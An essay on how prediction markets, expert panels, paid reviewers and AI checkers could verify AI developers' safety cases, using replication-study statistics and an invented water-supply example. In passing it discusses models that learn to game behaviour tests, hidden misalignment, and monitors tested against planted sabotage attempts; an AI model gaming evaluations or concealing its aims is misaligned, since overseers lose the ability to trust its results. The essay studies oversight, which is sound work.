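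Education papers had the highest estimated replication rate of any field, 63%, and the lowest reproduction rate, 25%. Economics papers had the lowest replication rate, 43%, and nearly the highest reproduction rate, 70%. These estimates are rough, and the replication rate for education could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 86%. Still, a trader who bet on economics papers and against education papers would probably have made money if the market settled on reproduction, and might well have lost money if it settled on replication.

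Whoever writes the rule for a market on an AI safety claim would have the same power over who wins. In the invented water-supply case, the developer's model completed 12 of 200 tasks with one set of software tools, and a critic suspected it could complete 80 with a better set. A market that settled on a repeat of the developer's test would reward people who trusted the developer's score, while one that settled on the best score an outside team could get might reward the critic.

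### The four parts of a safety case

The water-supply developer's safety case has four parts, each needing a different kind of verdict: a test score, a calculation, an argument that the test would have revealed the danger, and a forecast.

The test score is the best subject for a market, because someone can run the test again. The rule would have to allow for luck, since a model that completed 12 tasks the first time might complete 9 or 15 the next. A sensible question would be whether the model completes more than 20 tasks, which corresponds to the 10% success rate that the developer assumed in its calculation. A model with a true success rate of 6% has about a 1% chance of doing so, compared with about 97% for a model with a true rate of 15%.

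Whoever does the rerun needs the original setup and must also look for faults in it. In SCORE, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when researchers had the data and code, but only 38% did when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, according to the Center for Open Science. So if an outsider had to guess at the developer's setup, a failed rerun would prove little. But even with the original setup, a rerun might crash on the same 30 tasks and give the same score.

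Rerunning a test of whether a model is well behaved may settle even less. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game such tests. A model that had learned to game them would probably get the same good score again.

The calculation suits a referee like ERROR's. Anyone can confirm that 0.1 to the fourth power is 1 in 10,000, so a market on the arithmetic would be pointless. The disputed assumption is that an attacker gets one try at each step. A referee could hear both sides and rule that the developer has not justified it, without deciding how many tries a real attacker would get. The developer would then have to defend the assumption with evidence, or recalculate with ten tries at each step and explain why an 18% chance of success is acceptable. ERROR's organizers may gain some relevant experience, since they told Nature in 2024 that they had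 applied for Swiss funding to expand into AI research. However, checking a published paper is easier than checking a confidential safety case.

The argument that the test would have revealed the danger calls for a broader judgment, because it can fail even if every statement in it is true. For example, the developer's engineers may have tried hard to get the best performance from the model, but not hard enough. METR faced this sort of question in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and two competent reviewers could answer it differently. A scheme can still pay for such objections, but its rules should state that it is paying for what an expert found persuasive.

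Much of a real safety case is a matter of judgment. In its August report, Anthropic lists among its main claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient" and that catastrophic harm from one form of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". No experiment could settle what counts as sufficient, or how likely "somewhat likely" is. But an appendix describes evaluations of the company's automated monitoring that could be rerun.

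The forecast is the hardest part to settle. The developer puts the chance of a successful attack in the first year at no more than 1 in 1,000. If the true risk were 1 in 20 a year, it would take 59 years for the chance of seeing no successful attack at the waterworks to fall below 5%, and by then the model would no longer be in use. In any one year, a trader who correctly bet that the developer had understated the risk would still have a 19 in 20 chance of losing. If an attack did succeed, the trader would be paid only afterwards, too late to influence the decision to release the model.

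The developer also expects at most ten serious attempts in the year, and this part of the forecast is easier to check. Incident reports could disprove it, for example by recording thirty attempts, but they could not confirm it, because some attempts would go unnoticed.

### When most warnings are false

Forecasts cost less than rulings, so a funder might want to skip the ruling and treat a low market price as proof of a flaw. Whether that is reasonable depends heavily on the share of claims that are flawed (the base rate).

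SCORE's two teams of human forecasters were at most 78% accurate, and 51% of the papers in SCORE failed to replicate. The table shows the results for a hypothetical forecaster who correctly judges 78% of sound claims and 78% of flawed ones. It compares 1,000 claims of which 51% are flawed with 1,000 claims of which only 5% are flawed.

| | 51% flawed | 5% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed claims | 510 | 50 |
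| Correct warnings | 398 | 39 |
| False warnings | 108 | 209 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 79% | 16% |

As with the AI tools that flag errors in papers, warnings become less reliable as flaws become rarer. In the second column, the forecaster would have to be right 95% of the time for half of the warnings to be correct. If one claim in 1,000 were flawed, only about one in 280 warnings from a forecaster with 78% accuracy would be correct.

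Real forecasters are better at recognizing sound claims than flawed ones. In the four replication projects that ended before SCORE's results came out, the market price was below 50% for 28 of the 53 findings that failed to replicate and for only three of the 50 that replicated. If forecasters did as well on a set of claims of which 5% were flawed, about 32% of their warnings would be correct, but nearly half of the flawed claims would get no warning.

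A warning that is probably false can still be useful. Suppose a check costs $2,900, roughly ERROR's budget for one review, and always finds the flaw if there is one. If 5% of claims are flawed, checking claims at random would cost $58,000 for each flaw found. Checking only the claims that the 78% forecaster warned about would cost about $18,000. So a funder could sensibly use a market to decide which claims a referee should check first, but rejecting a claim based on the market alone would usually be a mistake.

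Nobody knows the base rate of flaws in AI safety claims, and it must depend on what counts as a flaw. Jurkovic and colleagues, like METR in May, found Anthropic's argument inadequate but accepted its conclusion. These few reviews cover a single company, but they suggest that weak arguments may be common even where false conclusions are rare. A market on whether a referee will find a serious gap in the argument might have a base rate like SCORE's, while a market on whether the system will cause a catastrophe would have a very low one.

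### Getting a verdict on more claims

A scheme could rerun a random sample of claims and pay only for correct forecasts on those, so it wouldn't need to settle every claim. Suppose a developer makes 200 claims about test scores, and an outside laboratory reruns ten of them, chosen at random after the forecasts are in. Each claim has a 5% chance of being chosen, so a $50 reward for a correct forecast would have to rise to $1,000 to keep forecasters' average earnings the same. Forecasters would have a reason to take all 200 claims seriously.

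Forecasters would also have to accept being paid for only one in twenty of their forecasts, which may put off people who need the money. The draw must also be random, and SCORE's was only partly so. The reruns would be a poor safeguard, because if three of the 200 claims were badly wrong, a sample of ten would include at least one of them only about 14% of the time. A larger limitation is that the method works only for claims that somebody can rerun, which excludes claims that are themselves arguments or forecasts.

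A panel could rule on those. The organizers would open a market on an objection, such as the one about repeated tries, and settle the market months later by majority vote of, say, five experts who had seen the confidential evidence. This would produce a verdict on nearly any objection, much sooner than waiting for a catastrophe would.

But traders would then be predicting the panel's decision rather than whether the objection is right. Suppose a trader thinks the objection has a 70% chance of being right but only a 30% chance of being upheld, because they expect the panel to come from companies that make the same assumption as the developer. If a share that pays $1 when the panel upholds the objection costs 50 cents, the trader should bet against an objection they think is probably right. Surrogate scoring, SCORE's way of paying for forecasts that nobody would test, had much the same weakness.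 Unlike surrogate scoring, though, a panel reads the evidence before it decides, so a critic has some chance of changing its mind.

A larger panel would help mainly if its members made their mistakes independently. Choosing the members by lot after trading ends would make it harder for traders to bet on members' known opinions, and publishing the members' reasons would let outsiders see what persuaded them. The organizers could also send a random fifth of the cases to a second panel. If the two panels disagreed on a quarter of these, readers would know not to treat a single verdict as the truth. None of these measures would remove a bias shared by the whole field from which the panels were drawn.

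The organizers should also ask the panel whether the argument was good enough on the evidence available when the developer made its decision. A panel that meets a year after release will know whether anything went wrong, and if nothing did, it may be tempted to approve a bad argument. In its May review, METR kept the question of whether the argument was good enough separate from the question of whether anything had gone wrong.

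The remaining option is to pay only for claims narrow enough to settle easily. The developer might claim that its monitors flag at least 90% of 500 planted sabotage attempts, instead of claiming that "our monitoring would catch a misaligned model". An outsider with access could test the narrower claim in days, and the result would leave little to dispute.

But the planted attempts may be easier to spot than real ones, and narrow claims leave out questions like that. A developer that chooses its own narrow claims will also tend to choose ones it expects to pass. A scheme limited to narrow claims could have paid METR for finding the miscounted response in Anthropic's survey, but not for objecting that the survey was weak evidence.

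## Who would take part, and what they would need

A scheme that pays outsiders to test even a narrow safety claim needs a developer who will share the evidence and reviewers who can understand it. At ERROR, few authors agree to a review and few qualified people want to do one. A scheme for AI safety claims would have the same problems and others besides, because the evidence is secret and many of the people who understand it work for developers.

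### Consent

By August 2024, only 13% of the authors that ERROR approached had agreed to a review. Elson accepts in *The ERROR project* that many highly cited papers will go unchecked as a result. The papers that are checked can also give a misleading picture of the rest.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 influential papers contain a major error. Their authors don't know about the error, but they know whether their files are messy, and messy files and errors tend to occur together. If authors agree to a review for 15% of the sound papers but only 5% of the flawed ones, the program reviews 120 sound papers and 10 flawed ones. The consent rate is then 13%, the same as ERROR's. A perfect reviewer would find major errors in about 8% of the reviewed papers, compared with 20% of the full 1,000.

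*Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models journal submission by authors who have some private sense of how good their work is. An author submits to a top journal if the chance of acceptance, multiplied by the value of publishing there, at least equals the cost of submitting. If publication is worth five times the cost, a one-in-five chance is enough. Accurate reviewers deter authors with weak papers. When reviewers make more mistakes, more of these authors submit, the extra papers overload the reviewers, and accuracy drops further.

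If a government made outside review a condition of release, developers could no longer refuse it. Reviewers would then see the safety case for every released model, instead of only those from the most confident or best organized companies. But developers would still decide when to submit and how much care to take. If releasing a model is worth 100 times the cost of writing a safety case, even a weak case with a 1% chance of approval is worth submitting. A regulator could discourage this by penalizing failed submissions, for example with a three-month wait before the next attempt. It would also need enough reviewers from the start, because if a compulsory scheme fell behind, as ERROR has, it would have to delay releases or approve models without proper review.

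Forcing developers to take part may also make them less helpful. Scientists whose papers ERROR reviewed promised to cooperate, but a company that has no choice may answer only the exact questions it is asked. The rules would therefore have to list the evidence it must supply. A rule that applies only at public release would also not cover models that only a company's own staff use, such as one of those in Anthropic's August report. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documentation before training continues, which would apply earlier.

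### Access to the evidence

Checkers often lack the data they need to start. In SCORE's reproduction study, by Miske and 127 co-authors, data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science, so the results of most went unchecked. The researchers tested 143 papers and reproduced the results of 74% (about 106 papers) at least approximately and 54% precisely.

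| What the checkers had | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| A dataset they had to rebuild from public sources | 38% | 11% |

Access probably explains only part of the difference. Authors who share everything may also be more careful, and checkers who rebuild a dataset can make mistakes.

Economics and political science papers had higher reproduction rates than papers in other fields, and the Center for Open Science links this to differences in data availability. Journals across the social sciences have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code. Journals can require sharing because authors want to publish, and a regulator would have similar leverage over a developer that wants to release a model.

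An AI developer can't just post its files online, though. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could run the model without the company's safeguards. Internal tests may describe how to get dangerous help from the model, and incident records may reveal security holes. Companies also want to keep secrets from competitors, and an outsider often can't tell which of these reasons led a company to refuse to share its files.

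Many checks need less than full access. In the invented water-supply case, a critic needs only the safety case to object that the attacker gets just one try at each step. Finding the 30 crashed runs requires the test logs. To show that the model could complete 80 tasks with better software tools, a critic would have to run the model, but could do so on the developer's computers without having a copy of the weights.

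Anthropic and OpenAI already give confidential access to embedded evaluators, such as METR's team. Economists who work with confidential US census records have a comparable arrangement. They swear to protect the data, analyze them in a secure environment, and let the Census Bureau inspect their results before taking them away.

The Census Bureau inspects results to protect the people in its records, and has little stake in whether an economist's findings are flattering. But Anthropic decides what to remove from reviews of Anthropic, and in November it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A neutral third party with access to the full review could decide which redactions are necessary for security. This would give readers some reason to believe the company hadn't removed evidence to avoid embarrassment, though the evidence still wouldn't be public.

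### How many people could do the work

The pool of independent reviewers is small compared with the research staff of the companies they would review. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers. The figure is rough because some companies publish little about their staff, but Google's report on a single model, Gemini 1.5, lists 1,135 contributors. Perhaps 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, not counting many academics whose employers don't use that label.

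Even those 600 are not all outsiders. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists Anthropic, DeepMind, Google Research and Meta among the organizations that do AI safety work, alongside nonprofits, university groups and the UK's AI Security Institute.

How many people have ties to a developer depends on what counts as a tie. Suppose a third of the 600 work for developers, and half of the other 400 used to work for the company under review, receive money or computing credits from it, live with one of its employees or hope to get a job there. If a quarter of the remaining 200 know the relevant subject, such as attacks on industrial computers, that leaves 50 people, most of whom already have full-time jobs. I made up these fractions, but the number would be in the hundreds only if they were far too pessimistic.

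The pool of potential reviewers is growing. More than 2,000 people were expected to complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, although recent graduates may not be able to judge a safety case for a frontier model, and some will go to work for developers.

*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) looks for reviewers in the consulting industry. It starts from the view that few organizations outside a handful of leading AI companies and academic groups can do difficult alignment and evaluation work quickly. To find out whether consultants could help, its authors used LinkedIn resumes to estimate how many machine learning researchers consulting firms employ. They then tested firms in a several-day work trial and compared the results with those of AI agents and other companies.

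A work trial is a sensible way to choose reviewers, because a resume is weak evidence that someone can find a flaw. But a trial doesn't test independence. A consulting firm that makes money by helping clients use a developer's models has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if its evaluators are excellent.

A market needs less from each participant. One trader in a replication market may understand the statistics and another may know that similar experiments have failed, and the price can reflect what both know. The first psychology markets needed only about 50 traders, none of whom had to check a whole paper. But markets work badly when the evidence is confidential. If each person who sees a secret document has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 6% for a team of six and 63% for a crowd of 100. A developer could reasonably share its test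 logs with the team but not with the crowd.

### Traders who know too much

The economics replication markets barred the original authors from trading. In a market on a safety claim, the developer's employees and any reviewers with confidential access would have the best information.

One argument for letting employees trade is that an engineer who knew that 30 test runs had crashed could bet against the claim without confronting a manager, and everyone else could take the falling price as a warning. But in a market like the ones described earlier, with b set at 100, the engineer could win at most $69.31 from the market maker. To offer a possible profit of $10,000, the sponsor would have to raise b to about 14,400 and risk losing $10,000 on every claim.

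The developer could trade too. Pushing the price of "safe" from 50% to 90% would cost $161 in the small market and about $23,000 in the large one. A company about to release a major product could easily afford either. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back down, but only if they knew it was wrong and had enough money to trade.

An employee can also influence the result. Someone who had bet that a monitoring system would fail its next test would gain by leaving a fault unrepaired until the market settled. An employee who owned shares in the company might instead want to keep bad news quiet. A sudden drop in the prediction market's price could also alert attackers to a weakness before anyone had fixed it.

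The organizers should bar employees and reviewers from trading, and give them a protected way to report flaws instead. They would struggle to enforce the ban, since an employee could ask a friend to bet. The ban would also limit the market to people who have only public information. METR formed a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that the public never saw, so traders without those examples might well have set too favorable a price.

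### Does paying reviewers work?

Bergstrom and Gross point out that because journals rely on unpaid reviewers, they can't raise wages when reviewers are scarce. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026) describes paying reviewers as still extremely rare, four years after the psychologist Jonas Kunst founded a small publisher that does it. Two journals have measured the effects of paying reviewers, with very different results.

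*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports a trial at the journal Critical Care Medicine from September 2023 to March 2024. The journal offered reviewers $250 in its invitations for two weeks, then nothing for the next two, and kept alternating. It sent 715 invitations in all.

The journal Biology Open signs contracts with reviewers in advance and pays them £220 per manuscript if they deliver a good review on time. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives the results for papers submitted in 2025.

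| | Critical Care Medicine, unpaid | Critical Care Medicine, $250 | Biology Open, unpaid | Biology Open, £220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 47.8% | 52.7% | 23% | 67% |
| Accepted reviews completed | 88% | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Invitations needed per completed review | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Average time | 12 days per review | 11 days per review | 37.7 working days to a first decision | 5.5 working days to a first decision |

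At Critical Care Medicine, offering reviewers $250 raised the share of invitations that led to a completed review from 42.2% to 49.8%. The journal paid $51,500 for 206 reviews but would have received all but about 31 of them without the offer, so each extra review cost about $1,600. Editors rated 205 of the 333 paid and unpaid reviews and saw no difference in quality between the two groups.

Biology Open's results look far better, but money was only one of several changes. The paid reviewers had applied for the work, had finished their PhDs at least five years earlier and had agreed to return reviews within four days. Daniel Gorelick, the journal's editor, told Wilson (2026) in an *ECR Asks* interview that the journal grades each review, doesn't pay for poor ones and doesn't rehire the reviewers who wrote them. The journal didn't assign papers to paid or unpaid review at random, so we can't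 tell how much of the improvement came from the £220 payment.

The quality of the reviews doesn't seem to have suffered. Editors gave fewer low scores to the paid reviews, and the journal accepted 59% of the papers with paid reviews and 61% of the others. Gorelick helped design the scheme and write the study, so he has an interest in the outcome. But generous grading can't explain a fall in turnaround time from more than seven weeks to just over one.

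The comparison suggests that offering a stranger $250 by email does little, and that a similar sum may do much more as part of a standing arrangement with people who want the work. ERROR is closer to the first approach, because it looks for a new reviewer for each paper. A safety scheme could recruit, test and vet its reviewers, and have them sign confidentiality agreements, before any safety case arrived.

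Running such a pool costs more than the reviewers' fees. Biology Open's 2024 pilot handled 20 manuscripts, which came from just two of the journal's ten academic editors, according to PREreview. *Biology Open 2024* gives the average time to a first decision as 4.6 working days. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) puts the pilot's cost at between £50,000 and £60,000, of which only £16,820 went to reviewers. Most of the rest paid for staff and software, and £5,815 went on legal fees for the contracts. Some of these were one-time costs.

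The journal sometimes had nobody in its reviewer pool with the right expertise. It sent those papers through ordinary unpaid review, according to Gorelick (2026) in *Biology Open 2025*. A safety scheme with 50 possible reviewers would lack the right expertise more often, and might have no ordinary review system to use instead.

### What a safety reviewer would cost

Critical Care Medicine's $250 comes to about $42 an hour for an average six-hour review, while ERROR's highest basic fee comes to about $29 an hour for a week's work. ERROR pays less per hour for a harder job, which makes its shortage of reviewers less surprising.

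People who can check frontier AI systems are likely to expect much more. The estimate for checking OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts implies roughly $1,000 a day. At that rate, 1,000 francs pays for little more than a day of work, and a two-week review costs about $10,000. If an AI researcher earns $300,000 a year, two weeks of salary is about $12,000. Gorelick told Wilson that he had wanted to pay more than £220, and joked that a Nobel Prize winner would charge far more.

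These sums are still small for the companies involved. Fifty reviews at $12,000 each would cost $600,000, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on embedded evaluation. A funder could easily pay reviewers more than ERROR does, but it would be competing with everyone else for the same few dozen people.

Whoever pays for a review should think carefully about who grades it. Biology Open's editors can be trusted to refuse payment for a bad review because they want an accurate one. A developer with the same power could call a harsh review a poor one and never hire that reviewer again.

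### AI systems as paid checkers

AI systems could relieve much of the shortage of skilled labor. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well language models find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. Early in 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors with a model fell about 90-fold in a year.

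The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error of a kind listed in the researchers' codebook. Models found a smaller share when a paper contained several errors. Their confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which results could safely go unchecked, so a person still has to check even high-confidence flags.

A safety case contains many errors that such a system should catch, like a miscounted survey response or a score that includes crashed runs. It also contains claims unlike anything in a codebook. For example, to judge whether the developer's engineers tried hard enough to get the best performance from their model, a checker has to know what they could have tried.

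The best AI model for checking a company's safety claims may be the company's own. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August risk report, but Claude's opinion is weak evidence about whether Claude is hiding its aims. A competitor's model might be more independent, but the competitor has its own commercial interests, and the developer won't want to send confidential logs to a rival's servers.

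Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid both problems. Reviewers could run them on a computer inside the developer's building, so nothing confidential leaves. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that groups of models, most of them open-weight, were highly cost-effective. Reviewers could also test any checker by planting flaws in a copy of the safety case and counting how many it finds. A checker that does well can find flaws like the planted ones, but it might still not report a flaw its maker wanted to hide.

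None of this produces a trusted ruling. A safety scheme that paid for every AI-generated objection would soon have a backlog like Knuth's. The two sides could agree in advance to use an AI model as the referee, which would be fast and cheap. But a developer with access to the same model could privately test drafts of its argument on it, rewriting until one passed.
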